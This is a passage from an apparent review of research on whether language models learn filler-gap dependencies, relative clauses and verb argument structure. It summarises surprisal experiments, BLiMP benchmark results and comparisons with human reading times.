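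Length mostly cancels out in the four-sentence design, because replacing "that" with "what" doesn't change the number of words. Dividing by clause length, as Ozaki and colleagues did, partly undoes this, because the clause with a gap is shorter and the division gives more weight to the filler's effect on it.

Benchmarks of this size must be generated automatically. BLiMP's scripts insert words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries into templates that linguists wrote, which sometimes produces odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the difference between them still reflects grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences and that the sentences vary little in structure. The lack of variety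 is the more serious problem for gaps, because a model that had learned only one template's arrangement of phrases could get all thousand pairs generated from it right.

Word frequency can still distort the result after these precautions. The interaction removes the effect of the general frequency of the words after the verb, but not of their association with a particular opening. Ozaki and colleagues point out that "know that" and "know who" may differ in frequency, which can affect the probability of every later word. SLOR corrects only for the frequency of single words, so it does not solve this problem. Using many different openings helps, as Jian and Manning found with their nine verbs.

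### Can probability stand for grammaticality?

Even a well-designed test measures probability, and many grammatical sentences are improbable. A language model assigns every string a nonzero probability, so a sufficiently long grammatical sentence will always be less probable than some short ungrammatical one.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical underestimates what it has learned about grammar. To answer, the model must also have learned what "grammatical" means. A model trained on text without that word could predict sentences just as well and still answer incorrectly.

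Hu and colleagues instead try to work out when a comparison of probabilities is informative. They treat each string s as the result of someone trying to express a message m, either according to the grammar (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

The probability of a string therefore depends on both how likely its message is and whether it contains an error. GPT-2, for instance, gives the ungrammatical "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. If two strings express the same message and only one contains an error, the message affects both equally, so the difference in their probabilities reflects the error. In this account, a minimal pair is two such strings that differ by a single error.

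As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated across about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. The models' preferences within pairs also correlated with differences in human acceptability ratings.

Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences poorly when the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing. Even with corrections for length and word frequency, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. On the original pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time.

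Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should be expected, since unpaired sentences express different messages. Their reply explains why the threshold test fails, but it does not show that models represent grammaticality separately from probability. A model without such a representation could produce the same overlap in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

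Gap sentences fit the account only loosely. "\*I know that the lion devoured at sunrise" is one word away from both "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" and "I know that the lion devoured it at sunrise", so its intended message is unclear. The two frames about selling land clearly express different messages. This is another reason to prefer four sentences to two, since part of the difference in message cancels along with word frequency. In 2018, Wilcox and colleagues only wanted to find out whether networks capture the dependency between fillers and gaps at all, and did not propose to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

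### Surprisal and human readers

Surprisal also appeals to researchers because it correlates with human reading times. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, tested how well it predicts reading times for difficult sentences, including relative clauses. They had 2,000 people read sentences by pressing a key to reveal each word. They estimated from ordinary sentences that each extra bit of surprisal adds about one millisecond to the time people spend on a word, plus smaller delays on the words that follow. They then used these estimates to predict reading times for the difficult sentences, with surprisal from an LSTM and from GPT-2.

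The models predicted delays that were much too small. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the words "fed the lamb" are a relative clause without "who was", but readers discover this only at "remained". Just after that word, readers took about 202 milliseconds longer than in the version with "who was", while the models predicted about 7 milliseconds.

For full relative clauses, Huang and colleagues compared "The bus driver that the kids followed", where the gap is the object, with "The bus driver that followed the kids", where it is the subject. People generally find the object type harder. Readers slowed down at "followed", but if surprisal explained the difficulty, they should have slowed down at "the", the first word to show that the subject position is not a gap. The slowdown at "followed" would fit a difficulty in linking the verb to its distant object. The researchers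 are cautious about this interpretation because slowdowns in key-press experiments often appear a word or two late.

Reading difficulty is not a measure of grammaticality either. An agreement error, as in "the doctors stops", slowed readers by 57 milliseconds, far less than the grammatical sentence about the lamb did.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers separates two parts of the difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read similar sentences and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers' eyes moved on to the next word, surprisal predicted most of the delays well. In these cases, readers spent 17 milliseconds longer on "the" in object relatives than in subject relatives (95% credible interval 3 to 31), and GPT-2's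 surprisal predicted 14.

Surprisal did not account for rereading. Backward eye movements from "the" were 109% more frequent in object relatives, but the largest predicted increase was 36%. At the following noun, they were 154% more frequent, and the largest predicted increase was 24%. A better language model is unlikely to close this difference, since models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects for sentences like the one about the lamb. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures how people build a sentence's structure during normal reading, but not the difficulty of noticing and repairing a mistake.

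The result for "the" is the most relevant to gap tests. At that word, a reader who expects the subject of the relative clause to be missing finds its position filled, and the first bracket of the licensing interaction measures this situation. The model's surprisal there matches the size of the human delay, at least while the reader's eyes keep moving forward. But surprisal poorly predicts how hard people find the whole sentence.

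## Do models expect gaps where the structure calls for them?

Wilcox and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on sentences from a toy grammar and had some success in getting them to predict the gap after the verb of an object relative clause. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran the main tests on models trained on ordinary text. Those results are an outdated guide to what models can do, but they still give the clearest view of which rules a model's predictions follow, because the experimenters measured surprisal at the gap itself. Evidence on the newest models comes mostly from their answers to questions about sentences and from the text they write.

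### The 2018 experiments

Wilcox and colleagues tested two existing LSTMs. The larger one, from Google, had two hidden layers of 8,196 units each and was trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which consists of news text. The smaller one, from Gulordava and colleagues, had two hidden layers of 650 units each and was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text. As a baseline, they trained a 5-gram model on the same news text as the Google model.

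Their first experiment used 21 sets of embedded questions with gaps in three positions, shortened here:

- I know who __ showed the presentation to the visitors.
- I know what the businessman showed __ to the visitors.
- I know who the businessman showed the presentation to __.

In the full sentences, a phrase such as "despite protocol" or "my brother said" followed the wh-word. Without this phrase, sentences with a subject gap would have contained uncommon word pairs, such as "who showed", and the rarity of those pairs would have affected the surprisal.

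Both LSTMs had a positive licensing interaction in all three gap positions (p < 0.001), while the 5-gram model's interaction was exactly zero. Just after the gap, the LSTMs' interactions did not differ significantly in size between positions. Over the whole clause, the Google model's interaction was larger for subject gaps than for the other two, but the smaller LSTM did not show this difference. Wilcox and colleagues compare the Google result with human reading, since people find subject relatives easier than object relatives, perhaps because they expect a gap in subject position.

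The second experiment added words between the filler and the gap by lengthening the subject of the embedded clause, as in "I know what your new friend from the south of France gave __ to Sam". The short versions had 3 to 5 extra words, the medium versions 6 to 8 and the long versions 8 to 12. Across these tests, 86.4% of the individual interactions were positive. Length made no significant difference in the Google model. In the smaller LSTM, it had an extremely small effect just after the gap and none over the whole clause.

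A few of these extra words made the task harder in ways other than adding length. One long version described the friend with the relative clause "who only just arrived last week", which has its own filler and subject gap. To predict the object gap after "gave", a model has to keep "what" available while it processes a complete second dependency.

In the third experiment, sentences had one filler and two gaps, as in "\*I know what __ devoured __ at sunrise". If a model has learned that a filler licenses only one gap, "what" should do little to make it expect a second gap after the first. In both LSTMs, the interaction at the object was significantly smaller when the subject was also missing (p < 0.001).

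These results show that the models aren't simply letting any later noun phrase go missing after a wh-word, since that rule would allow the second gap as readily as the first. But the models could still be following a slightly better linear rule, that exactly one phrase will be missing after a wh-word. That rule gives the right answer in all three experiments without referring to clauses.

### Position and distance

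Wilcox, Futrell and Levy designed a test on which that rule fails. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, they added two transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-3, to the same two LSTMs. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion tokens of internet text and GPT-3 on about 114 billion words. On a new set of 63 basic sentences, all four models showed a significant licensing interaction for subject, object and prepositional gaps. In the Google LSTM, a filler lowered the surprisal of a subject gap by about 4 bits, making the gap about 16 times as probable.

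The test of structural position had 45 sets of sentences like these, again shortened:

- The fact that the reporter knows [who the witness surprised __] shocked the jury.
- \*The fact that the reporter knows [who the witness shocked the jury] surprised __.

In the starred sentence, "who" belongs to a clause that ends at "jury" without a gap, so the filler is still unused when the model reaches "surprised". A model that expected one missing phrase somewhere after each wh-word would now expect it more strongly, if anything. But if the model followed the hierarchical rule, it would drop the expectation at the end of the clause, and "who" would affect its predictions after "surprised" no more than "that" would.

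This test measures sensitivity to hierarchy more directly than the 2018 experiments because both sentences contain an unused filler followed by the same verb with its object missing, and nesting determines whether the gap is allowed. The gap in the starred sentence is also further from the filler, so the unboundedness test serves as a control for distance. It had 54 sets with two to five layers of clauses between "who" and the gap, beginning with "I know who the footman believed the countess offended __ at the ball".

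The unboundedness test alone provides little evidence about hierarchy, because the linear rule also predicts a gap in every sentence. The two tests together distinguish three possibilities.

| What the model has learned | Filler makes a gap more likely after its clause has ended | Filler makes a gap more likely several clauses down |
|---|---|---|
| One missing phrase after each filler | yes | yes |
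| A missing phrase close to each filler | no | no |
| A gap inside the filler's clause | no | yes |

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found the third pattern, at least approximately, in three of the four neural models. The table below gives the effect of the filler on a gap that comes too late, and the number of extra clauses (beyond the first two) that significantly weakened the licensing interaction.

| Model | Filler's effect on a gap after its clause has ended | Extra clauses before the interaction weakened | Drop after the clause ended was larger than distance explains |
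|---|---|---|---|
| Google LSTM | none detectable | 3 | yes |
| Wikipedia LSTM | reversed | 2 | yes |
| GPT-2 | none detectable | 1 | yes |
| GPT-3 | still present | 1 | no |

The interaction shrank but remained significant in every neural model at every depth (p < 0.001). For the gap alone, the filler's effect became indistinguishable from zero in GPT-2 at five layers of clauses and in GPT-3 at four and five. The last column, from an analysis that combined both tests, compares the drop when the filler's clause ends with the drop across extra layers of clauses.

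GPT-3 was trained on the most text but showed the weakest evidence of a hierarchical rule. Its licensing interaction fell after the clause had ended (p < 0.05), but mainly because the filler stopped affecting filled positions. "Who" still made a missing object more expected after the clause had ended, when it should not have. The filler's effect also weakened more over permitted distances in GPT-3 than in the LSTMs, so GPT-3's results are nearly the opposite of what the hierarchical rule predicts.

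Wilcox, Futrell and Levy suggest that the LSTMs' architecture makes them better models of human linguistic competence, at least for this dependency. Two models of each type are too few to settle that, especially as the four also differed in size and training text. There is stronger evidence that the models track the dependency. All four still distinguished fillers from non-fillers in sentences with four or more layers of clauses, which are very rare, and three did so while largely discounting fillers whose clause had ended.

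### Differences between constructions

All these sentences were embedded questions. Ozaki and colleagues tested the two LSTMs on several other constructions, all with object gaps, using 1,200 sentence sets for each. The table lists the constructions roughly from best learned to worst, with clefts and comparatives about equal. It also gives their frequency in two collections of parsed American English, one of *Wall Street Journal* articles and the other the Brown corpus, which covers a wider range of older texts.

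| Construction | Example | *Wall Street Journal* | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | Clara knows what Mary bought __ | 146 | 280 |
| Cleft | It was books that Mary bought __ | 65 | 108 |
| Comparative | Mary bought more books than John bought __ | 41 | 9 |
| "Tough" construction | These books are impossible to finish __ | 79 | 36 |
| Topicalization | These books, Mary bought __ | 14 | 119 |

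For embedded questions, both LSTMs showed the expected interaction on all three measures: local surprisal, surprisal over the whole clause, and SLOR. The Google model also showed it for clefts, comparatives and "tough" constructions. The smaller model showed it for clefts and comparatives only on the two broader measures, and never for "tough" constructions. With topicalization, a fronted phrase often made the gap more surprising in both models, the opposite of the expected effect.

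Ozaki and colleagues did not test relative clauses. Their design needs a nearly identical sentence without a filler, and they note that one is hard to construct for infinitival relatives such as "some options for you to choose from". Their clefts are the closest substitute, because "books that Mary bought __" looks just like a relative clause with "that". In one of the two cleft datasets, the version without a filler was "\*It was a fact that Mary bought". A model with the noun-plus-"that" rule would treat the two versions alike. Neither LSTM did so on every measure, but both may just have learned what follows "a fact that".

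The order of the constructions partly follows their frequency. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the absolute correlation between frequency and the size of the interaction was 0.65 to 0.75 for the Google model and 0.73 to 0.86 for the smaller one. In the Brown corpus, it was 0.13 to 0.52. Much of the difference between the two corpora comes from topicalization, which is the rarest of the five constructions in one and the second most common in the other. Desai and Nair describe performance as "highly correlated" with frequency, which is too strong for a comparison of five constructions. Ozaki and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had too little data.

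Frequency explains even less about the position of the gap. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy counted 21,041 subject gaps, 11,657 object gaps and 5,179 prepositional gaps in the *Wall Street Journal* sentences. A model that reproduced these proportions would have the strongest effects in subject position, but GPT-2 and both LSTMs had them in object position. Only GPT-3's effects came close to the order of frequency in the text.

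English may also be a favorable case. Desai and Nair note that results are more mixed for Norwegian and Dutch, whose filler-gap dependencies have a different structure.

### Does the filler's number reach the verb?

A model can predict a gap without keeping any information about the filler. In *Assessing the ability of Transformer-based Neural Models to represent structurally unbounded dependencies*, Da Costa and Chaves (2020) tested for that information with clefts such as "It was the lawyers who I think you said __ were upset". The missing phrase is the subject of "were", so the verb has to agree with "lawyers", not with the nearer subjects "I" and "you".

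They wrote 20 sets of sentences with one to four clauses between the noun and the verb. Each set combined a singular or plural noun with "was" or "were", for a total of 320 sentences. The useful comparison is between the same verb after different nouns. "Were" should be less surprising after "lawyers" than after "lawyer", even if a model gives "were" a higher probability in general because "you" has just appeared. They repeated the test with embedded questions, as in "Someone wondered which lawyers I think you said were upset".

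The two LSTMs from the earlier experiments did badly. The matching verb was generally no less surprising than the mismatched one. In the Google model, the correct verb after four clauses was more surprising than the wrong verb after one or two.

Transformers varied widely:

- Transformer-XL, a model designed for long texts, did only slightly better than the LSTMs.
- XLNet, which uses context on both sides of a word, had little consistent preference for the matching verb.
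- BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, favored the matching verb at every depth in clefts (p < 0.0001). In questions, its preference was unreliable only at four clauses.
- The 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which predicts the next word as the LSTMs do, favored the matching verb at every depth in both constructions. The preference shrank as the number of clauses grew.

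By 2020, a transformer trained only on next-word prediction could track a filler's grammatical number across four clauses, but not every transformer could.

BERT might have succeeded by matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence. Da Costa and Chaves checked this by filling the gap with a pronoun, as in "\*It was the boys who I think she were lost". "She" is now the subject, so "boys" should not affect the verb. BERT's preferences reversed, which means it did not simply copy the number of the first noun. Its predictions of gaps were less reliable. They were sensible when the hidden word was "at" in "What did we talk about __ at the party?" but wrong when it was a final adverb such as "yesterday".

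Da Costa and Chaves conclude that the LSTMs learned filler-gap dependencies "only very imperfectly", and they argue that nobody can claim a model has learned the dependency unless it has also learned the agreement that goes with it. That standard is reasonable for the full dependency, but the failure doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because an LSTM may track that a filler needs a gap and where its clause ends without tracking whether the filler was singular or plural.

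### Relative clauses in current models

Newer work supports the earlier finding that GPT-2 expects permitted gaps. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) reports that, across 33 sets of sentences, a filler lowered the surprisal of a single permitted gap by 3.50 bits on average. In some English sentences, one filler can serve two gaps, an exception to the restriction that Wilcox and colleagues tested in 2018. The second gap, which depends on the first, is called a parasitic gap. In these sentences, the filler lowered surprisal by 2.61 bits.

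Larger models also detect when the gap that supports a parasitic gap is missing. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) includes the example "\*Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?", where "it" fills the first gap. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA rejected most such sentences in English and Norwegian.

The most informative tests of large models on relative clauses are comprehension questions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models. The table shows results for two of the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, which did little reasoning before answering. Questions about object relatives were like "Who did the student like?", and questions about subject relatives were like "Did the chef hire someone?"

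| Type of relative clause | Example | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative inside another | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 98% | 98% |
| Subject relative | The chef which was hired last month worked overtime. | 98% | 100% |
| The same without "which was" | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 65% | 95% |

On these questions, the two models almost always identified the missing object of a verb and the missing subject of a passive when a word such as "that" or "which" marked the clause. Without a marker, "the chef hired" looks like the start of a sentence about a chef who hired someone, and GPT-5 often answered as if it were. More reasoning raised its score on these sentences by 29 percentage points.

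The nested object relatives are easier than they look. The question is always about the innermost clause, and the words "the teacher that the student liked" appear together in the sentence, so a model can answer correctly without working out whom the teacher called. The prompts also contained solved examples, including one about who called whom in "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday".

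Amouyal and colleagues also tested sentences with a single object relative clause, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain". GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 100%, but the questions were about who climbed the mountain. A correct answer shows that the model has separated the two clauses, but not whether it has linked "banker" to the gap after "praised".

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with up to six nested object relatives, with questions about every noun. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 answered about 80% of questions correctly with one relative clause and between 24% and 52% with six. Some questions were about chains of cause and effect, so the roughly 20% of wrong answers with one relative clause are not all errors about gaps.

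The test included sentences that swap the usual roles, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", to separate structure from general knowledge. With one or two relative clauses, the models did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the average difference was over nine percentage points. The models seem to have relied more on what usually happens when the structure became hard to follow. Extended reasoning improved accuracy, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, so the scores understate what models can do in 2026.

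Models can also do poorly on nested clauses because the task is unfamiliar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on verb agreement in nested structures, in which a three-word phrase between the embedded subject and its verb caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Two models improved significantly when the prompt included eight examples.

People do much worse than the strongest models on sentences with doubly nested clauses. Amouyal and colleagues' participants answered 32% of the questions about these clauses correctly, but they saw one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that mainstream language models have become less useful for studying how people predict words.

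People find the verb harder in object relatives than in subject relatives, but surprisal at the verb does not reproduce this difference. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains that in an object relative the subject comes before the verb, which makes the verb easier to predict. Even after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to reproduce the human pattern, the best model captured only 22% of the effect.

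Models also differ from one another on object relatives. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested sentences in which the verb inside the relative clause should agree with that clause's subject, not the noun before "that". Surprisal estimates varied widely between transformers, and none of the models predicted human reading times.

The most recent evidence comes from what models write. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or near-leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In conversation, most of the models used more object relatives without "that" than the human baseline of film and television subtitles. In one example, "a first name he'd never hear anyone use", no word marks the start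 of the relative clause, and the gap after "use" is in a clause embedded under "hear".

Clark and colleagues tested whether the models' subject matter was responsible by translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which kept most of the meaning but changed the wording. The original sentences generally had more object relatives without "that" or "which" than the translations, and fewer with one. The researchers suspect that training for mathematics, code and reasoning rewards short, dense text. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for length, and it came to favor shorter variants even in constructions that were not part of the fine-tuning.

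The LSTM in the 2016 agreement experiments did badly on unmarked relative clauses, but leading models in 2026 produce them routinely. Clark and colleagues used an automatic parser to measure how common these clauses were, so their figures don't show how often the models got the gaps wrong.

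## What do tests of verb-argument structure measure instead?

Gap tests depend on the model's knowledge of which verbs need an object. Researchers can test that knowledge directly by checking whether a model treats transitive and intransitive verbs differently. Both kinds of test concern what can follow a verb, but a model can pass an argument-structure test with less information about the rest of the sentence.

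### Changing the verb or changing the sentence

Jian and Manning ran both kinds of test on GPT-2, using pairs like these.

| Test | Words so far | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | The truck hadn't astounded | a noun phrase |
| Argument structure | The truck hadn't fallen | an adverb or the end of the sentence |
| Gap | The person that they sold the land to | a verb |
| Gap | The person thinks that they sold the land to | a noun phrase |

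In the argument-structure pair, only the verb changes. A model could pass by storing whether each verb takes an object ("astound" does, "fall" does not) and ignoring every word before the verb. In the gap pair, a stored fact about "sell" leads to the same prediction for both beginnings, because the words that distinguish them are outside the verb's phrase.

Jian and Manning's comparison groups differ in the same way. For transitivity, they compare one set of verbs with another, but for relative clauses, they compare the same verbs, such as "give", "sell" and "grant", with and without a gap.

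### Why a gap test depends on the verb

A model needs both kinds of knowledge to predict a gap, as these four sentences show.

| | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| "Cure" needs an object | \*I know that the doctor cured yesterday. | I know who the doctor cured yesterday. |
| "Sleep" takes no object | I know that the doctor slept yesterday. | \*I know who the doctor slept yesterday. |

"Yesterday" can directly follow the verb in two of the four sentences, and neither the verb nor the filler alone is enough to tell which two. A gap test uses only the "cure" row. A model that treats the object of "cure" as optional can fail the item even if it keeps track of fillers correctly.

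Comparing the two verbs without a filler helps identify such cases. "Yesterday" should be more surprising after "cured" than after "slept". If it isn't, the model may not have learned the verb.

One set in BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, tests this knowledge with pairs such as "Some glaciers are vaporizing" and "\*Some glaciers are scaring". Warstadt and colleagues report that GPT-2 preferred the acceptable sentence in 90% of pairs, slightly more often than individual human raters (86%). The Wikipedia LSTM, the smaller of the two LSTMs from the 2018 gap experiments, did so in only 73%, so some of its weaker results on gaps may come from verbs it had not learned.

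### How many examples a verb needs

A language model has to infer that a verb needs an object from the absence of sentences in which the object is missing. In *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), Wilcox, Qian and colleagues tested how much text this takes. They trained four models on about one million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and sorted the verbs into eight groups by how often they occurred in that text, from twice to 50 to 100 times.

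Two of the models, a 5-gram model and an LSTM, learned only from words. The other two also learned from parse trees, which show how each sentence divides into phrases. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) predicts the tree along with the words and combines the parts of each finished phrase into a single representation. An ActionLSTM predicts the same trees but does not combine the parts of each phrase.

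For each verb, the researchers compared a sentence with an object and one without, such as "The doctor can cure the patient today" and "\*The doctor can cure today". Half of the verbs were intransitive, so the correct sentence depended on the verb. A model that always preferred the sentence with an object, or always the one without, would score 50%.

They also tested the passive, in which the object of the active sentence becomes the subject. "The doctor was cured yesterday" is acceptable, but "\*The doctor was arrived yesterday" is not, because "arrive" takes no object that could become the subject. One version of the test used only verbs that never occurred in the passive in the training text. The table shows in how many of the eight frequency groups each model scored significantly above chance.

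| Test | 5-gram | LSTM | ActionLSTM | RNNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, "can cure" | 0 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Active, "cured" | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Passive, verb seen in passive | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same with a long modifier | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Passive, verb seen only in active | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| The same with a long modifier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The neural models often needed only two or three examples of a verb. The 5-gram model succeeded consistently only when "was" came directly before a verb it had seen in the passive. It failed when a modifier such as "quickly, suddenly, and entirely" came between "was" and the verb.

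The results for verbs seen only in the active are more informative. A model that had stored only which words follow each verb could do no better than chance at predicting whether these verbs can be passive. To do better, it has to connect taking an object in the active with being possible in the passive. All three neural models did this to some extent. The evidence is modest, because only 56 verbs qualified, none of the transitive ones were in the most frequent groups, and a score can be significantly above 50% and still be low. With a long modifier, the RNNG did better than the ActionLSTM, although both had learned from the same trees. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that the RNNG's advantage comes from using the tree to organise its computation.

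In the past-tense test, the LSTM was less accurate on more frequent verbs. Many "-ed" forms are both past tense and passive, and the more frequent ones were more often passive in the training text (a correlation of 0.39). In "The patient was cured", no object follows "cured", and the LSTM apparently learned from such sentences that "cured" does not need one. The two models trained on parse trees learned to label active and passive forms differently, and their accuracy did not fall as verb frequency rose.

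Relative clauses could mislead a model in the same way. In "the patient that the doctor cured yesterday", "cured" again has no object after it. A model that fails to connect "patient" with the gap could learn that "cure" is sometimes intransitive, which would make it worse at detecting gaps after "cure". Wilcox and colleagues showed this effect only for passives, but it suggests that recognising gaps and learning verbs' argument structure depend on each other.

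### Testing argument structure with invented words

The transfer from active to passive already goes beyond a list of facts about verbs. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, investigated how far such transfer goes. They distinguish these levels of knowledge:

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | how likely a particular word is in a particular context | "Ball" is likely after "the kid hit the". |
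| Type 1 | any word that can occur in one particular context can also occur in another | A likely object of "hit" is a likely subject of "was hit". |
| Type 2 | the same relation holds for all suitably related contexts | For any verb, likely objects in the active are likely subjects in the passive. |

They first tested Type 1 knowledge by teaching BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, the invented nouns "thax" and "gorx". A thax was something people spray or load, and a gorx was where it ends up, as in "I sprayed the thax onto the door". Each model saw only 12 such sentences, all with the same verb and arrangement. This training changed only the models' representations of the new nouns, so any ability to use the nouns in other sentence types had to come from earlier training.

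The test covered 78 sentence structures, including passives, questions, clefts and relative clauses, and added six similar verbs, such as "rub" and "pack". The models had to choose the correct noun for each position. BERT was right 89.2% of the time, DistilBERT 82.6% and RoBERTa 81.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures count only nouns that the model had learned to place correctly in the original type of sentence.

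Many of the structures contain filler-gap dependencies, as in "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?" In active sentences, a filler-gap dependency lowered accuracy by about 4 points in BERT and RoBERTa and 8 points in DistilBERT. Accuracy was lowest on sentences that combine a filler-gap dependency with a passive, as the "thax" question does.

The models succeeded largely by treating the new nouns like familiar ones. Their representation of "thax" came to resemble those of mass nouns, such as "paint", and their representation of "gorx" came to resemble those of count nouns. A model that has learned where "paint" can occur in each structure can put "thax" in the same places without having learned any general relation between the structures.

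To rule out this strategy, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blorked", and taught eight models which of twelve nouns could be its subjects and which could be its objects. They chose nouns that had shown no clear tendency toward either position, so that the verb would not resemble an existing one. The training sentences were all active, with the subject first. The examples below are adapted from their thought experiment about a video game in which players "blork" mushrooms.

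| Sentence type | Example | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Active, subject first | The gamer blorked the mushroom. | 64–80% |
| Active, object first | Which mushroom has the gamer blorked? | 49–65% |
| Passive, object first | The mushroom was blorked by the gamer. | 21–56% |
| Passive, subject first | Which gamer was the mushroom blorked by? | 41–54% |

The pattern fits a linear rule that treats the noun before the verb as the subject and the noun after it as the object. This rule gives the right answer for ordinary active sentences but the wrong one for ordinary passives, where seven of the eight models scored below chance. It gives no answer when both nouns come before the verb, and most models scored close to chance on those sentences.

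Another possible explanation for the passive results is that the models treated "blorked" as a verb with no passive, like "cost" ("\*Five dollars are cost by five tickets"). Their predictions for the two verbs resembled each other. This would not explain the results for active questions and clefts, which are possible even with "cost", as in "It was five dollars that five tickets cost".

These questions and clefts contain filler-gap dependencies, so the experiment partly tests how models handle them. The same kinds of model usually linked the filler to the right role when the verb was familiar, but most could not when it was "blorked", although the question had the same structure. Their success with fillers therefore depended partly on what they had learned about particular verbs. The experiment is more demanding than one that only tests whether a model predicts that something is missing after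 "devoured", because the model also has to identify which noun belongs there.

The experiments from 2020 and 2023 set different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In 2020, even a small LSTM could extend a new verb from active to passive, but it only had to recognise the verb as transitive, like thousands of others, and transitive verbs usually have a passive. In 2023, "blorked" came with its own unusual set of subjects and objects, and a model had to work out where each belonged.

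Wilson and colleagues did not test people on "blorked", so it is unclear how well people would do. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) gives the same invented verb to people and models, and points out that a verb's meaning affects this kind of generalisation in humans. In earlier experiments, children were more likely to extend a new verb from active to passive when its subject was someone performing an action. A verb with an arbitrary list of subjects and objects has little meaning of this kind.

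Even familiar argument structures may not be stored verb by verb. Construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, attributes them to patterns that can combine with many verbs. "Sneeze" normally has no object, but people understand "He sneezed the napkin off the table". *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two ideas using sets of 16 sentences that combined four verbs with four constructions. The researchers grouped the sentences by how similar their representations were in RoBERTa-type models. The groups mainly matched the verbs in a model trained on one million tokens, but mainly matched the constructions in models trained on 10 million or more. Sentences with the same construction also have similar kinds of words in a similar order, so the similarity of their representations need not come from their meaning.

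Argument-structure tests therefore measure anything from knowledge of simple facts about a verb to knowledge of relations that hold across sentence types, and they differ from gap tests only in degree. A model can use stored facts to pass a test that changes the verb in a fixed sentence, but a test that puts an invented verb in an unfamiliar structure can require as much abstraction as a gap test.

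### BLiMP scores for the two kinds of knowledge

Most of BLiMP's argument-structure pairs are simple, such as "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "\*Rose wasn't boasting Mark". If judging such pairs requires less information from the rest of the sentence, a 5-gram model should do relatively well on them.

| Category | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | 71.9% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
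| Filler-gap | 60.2% | 73.9% | 81.3% | 86.9% |

The 5-gram model was only 1.3 points behind the LSTM on argument structure but 13.7 points behind on fillers and gaps. It was trained on about 37 times as much text as the LSTM, which would have helped it learn individual verbs but could not let it use a filler more than four words back.

Although argument structure requires less context, GPT-2 fell further below human raters on that category overall (11.7 points) than on fillers and gaps (5.6 points). Warstadt and colleagues found this surprising, since a verb's arguments are usually next to it. They suggest that the meanings behind argument structure may be hard for models to learn, and that many verbs have unusual uses. For example, "boast" can take an object in "The spa boasts 10 pools", though not in the sentence about Mark.

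Later models show a similar order. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers that appeared up to July 2025, eleven of which reported BLiMP scores by category. The median score was below 75% for argument structure, higher for filler-gap dependencies, and above 85% for agreement. RoBERTa-large, the best model with complete results, matched or exceeded human raters in most categories.

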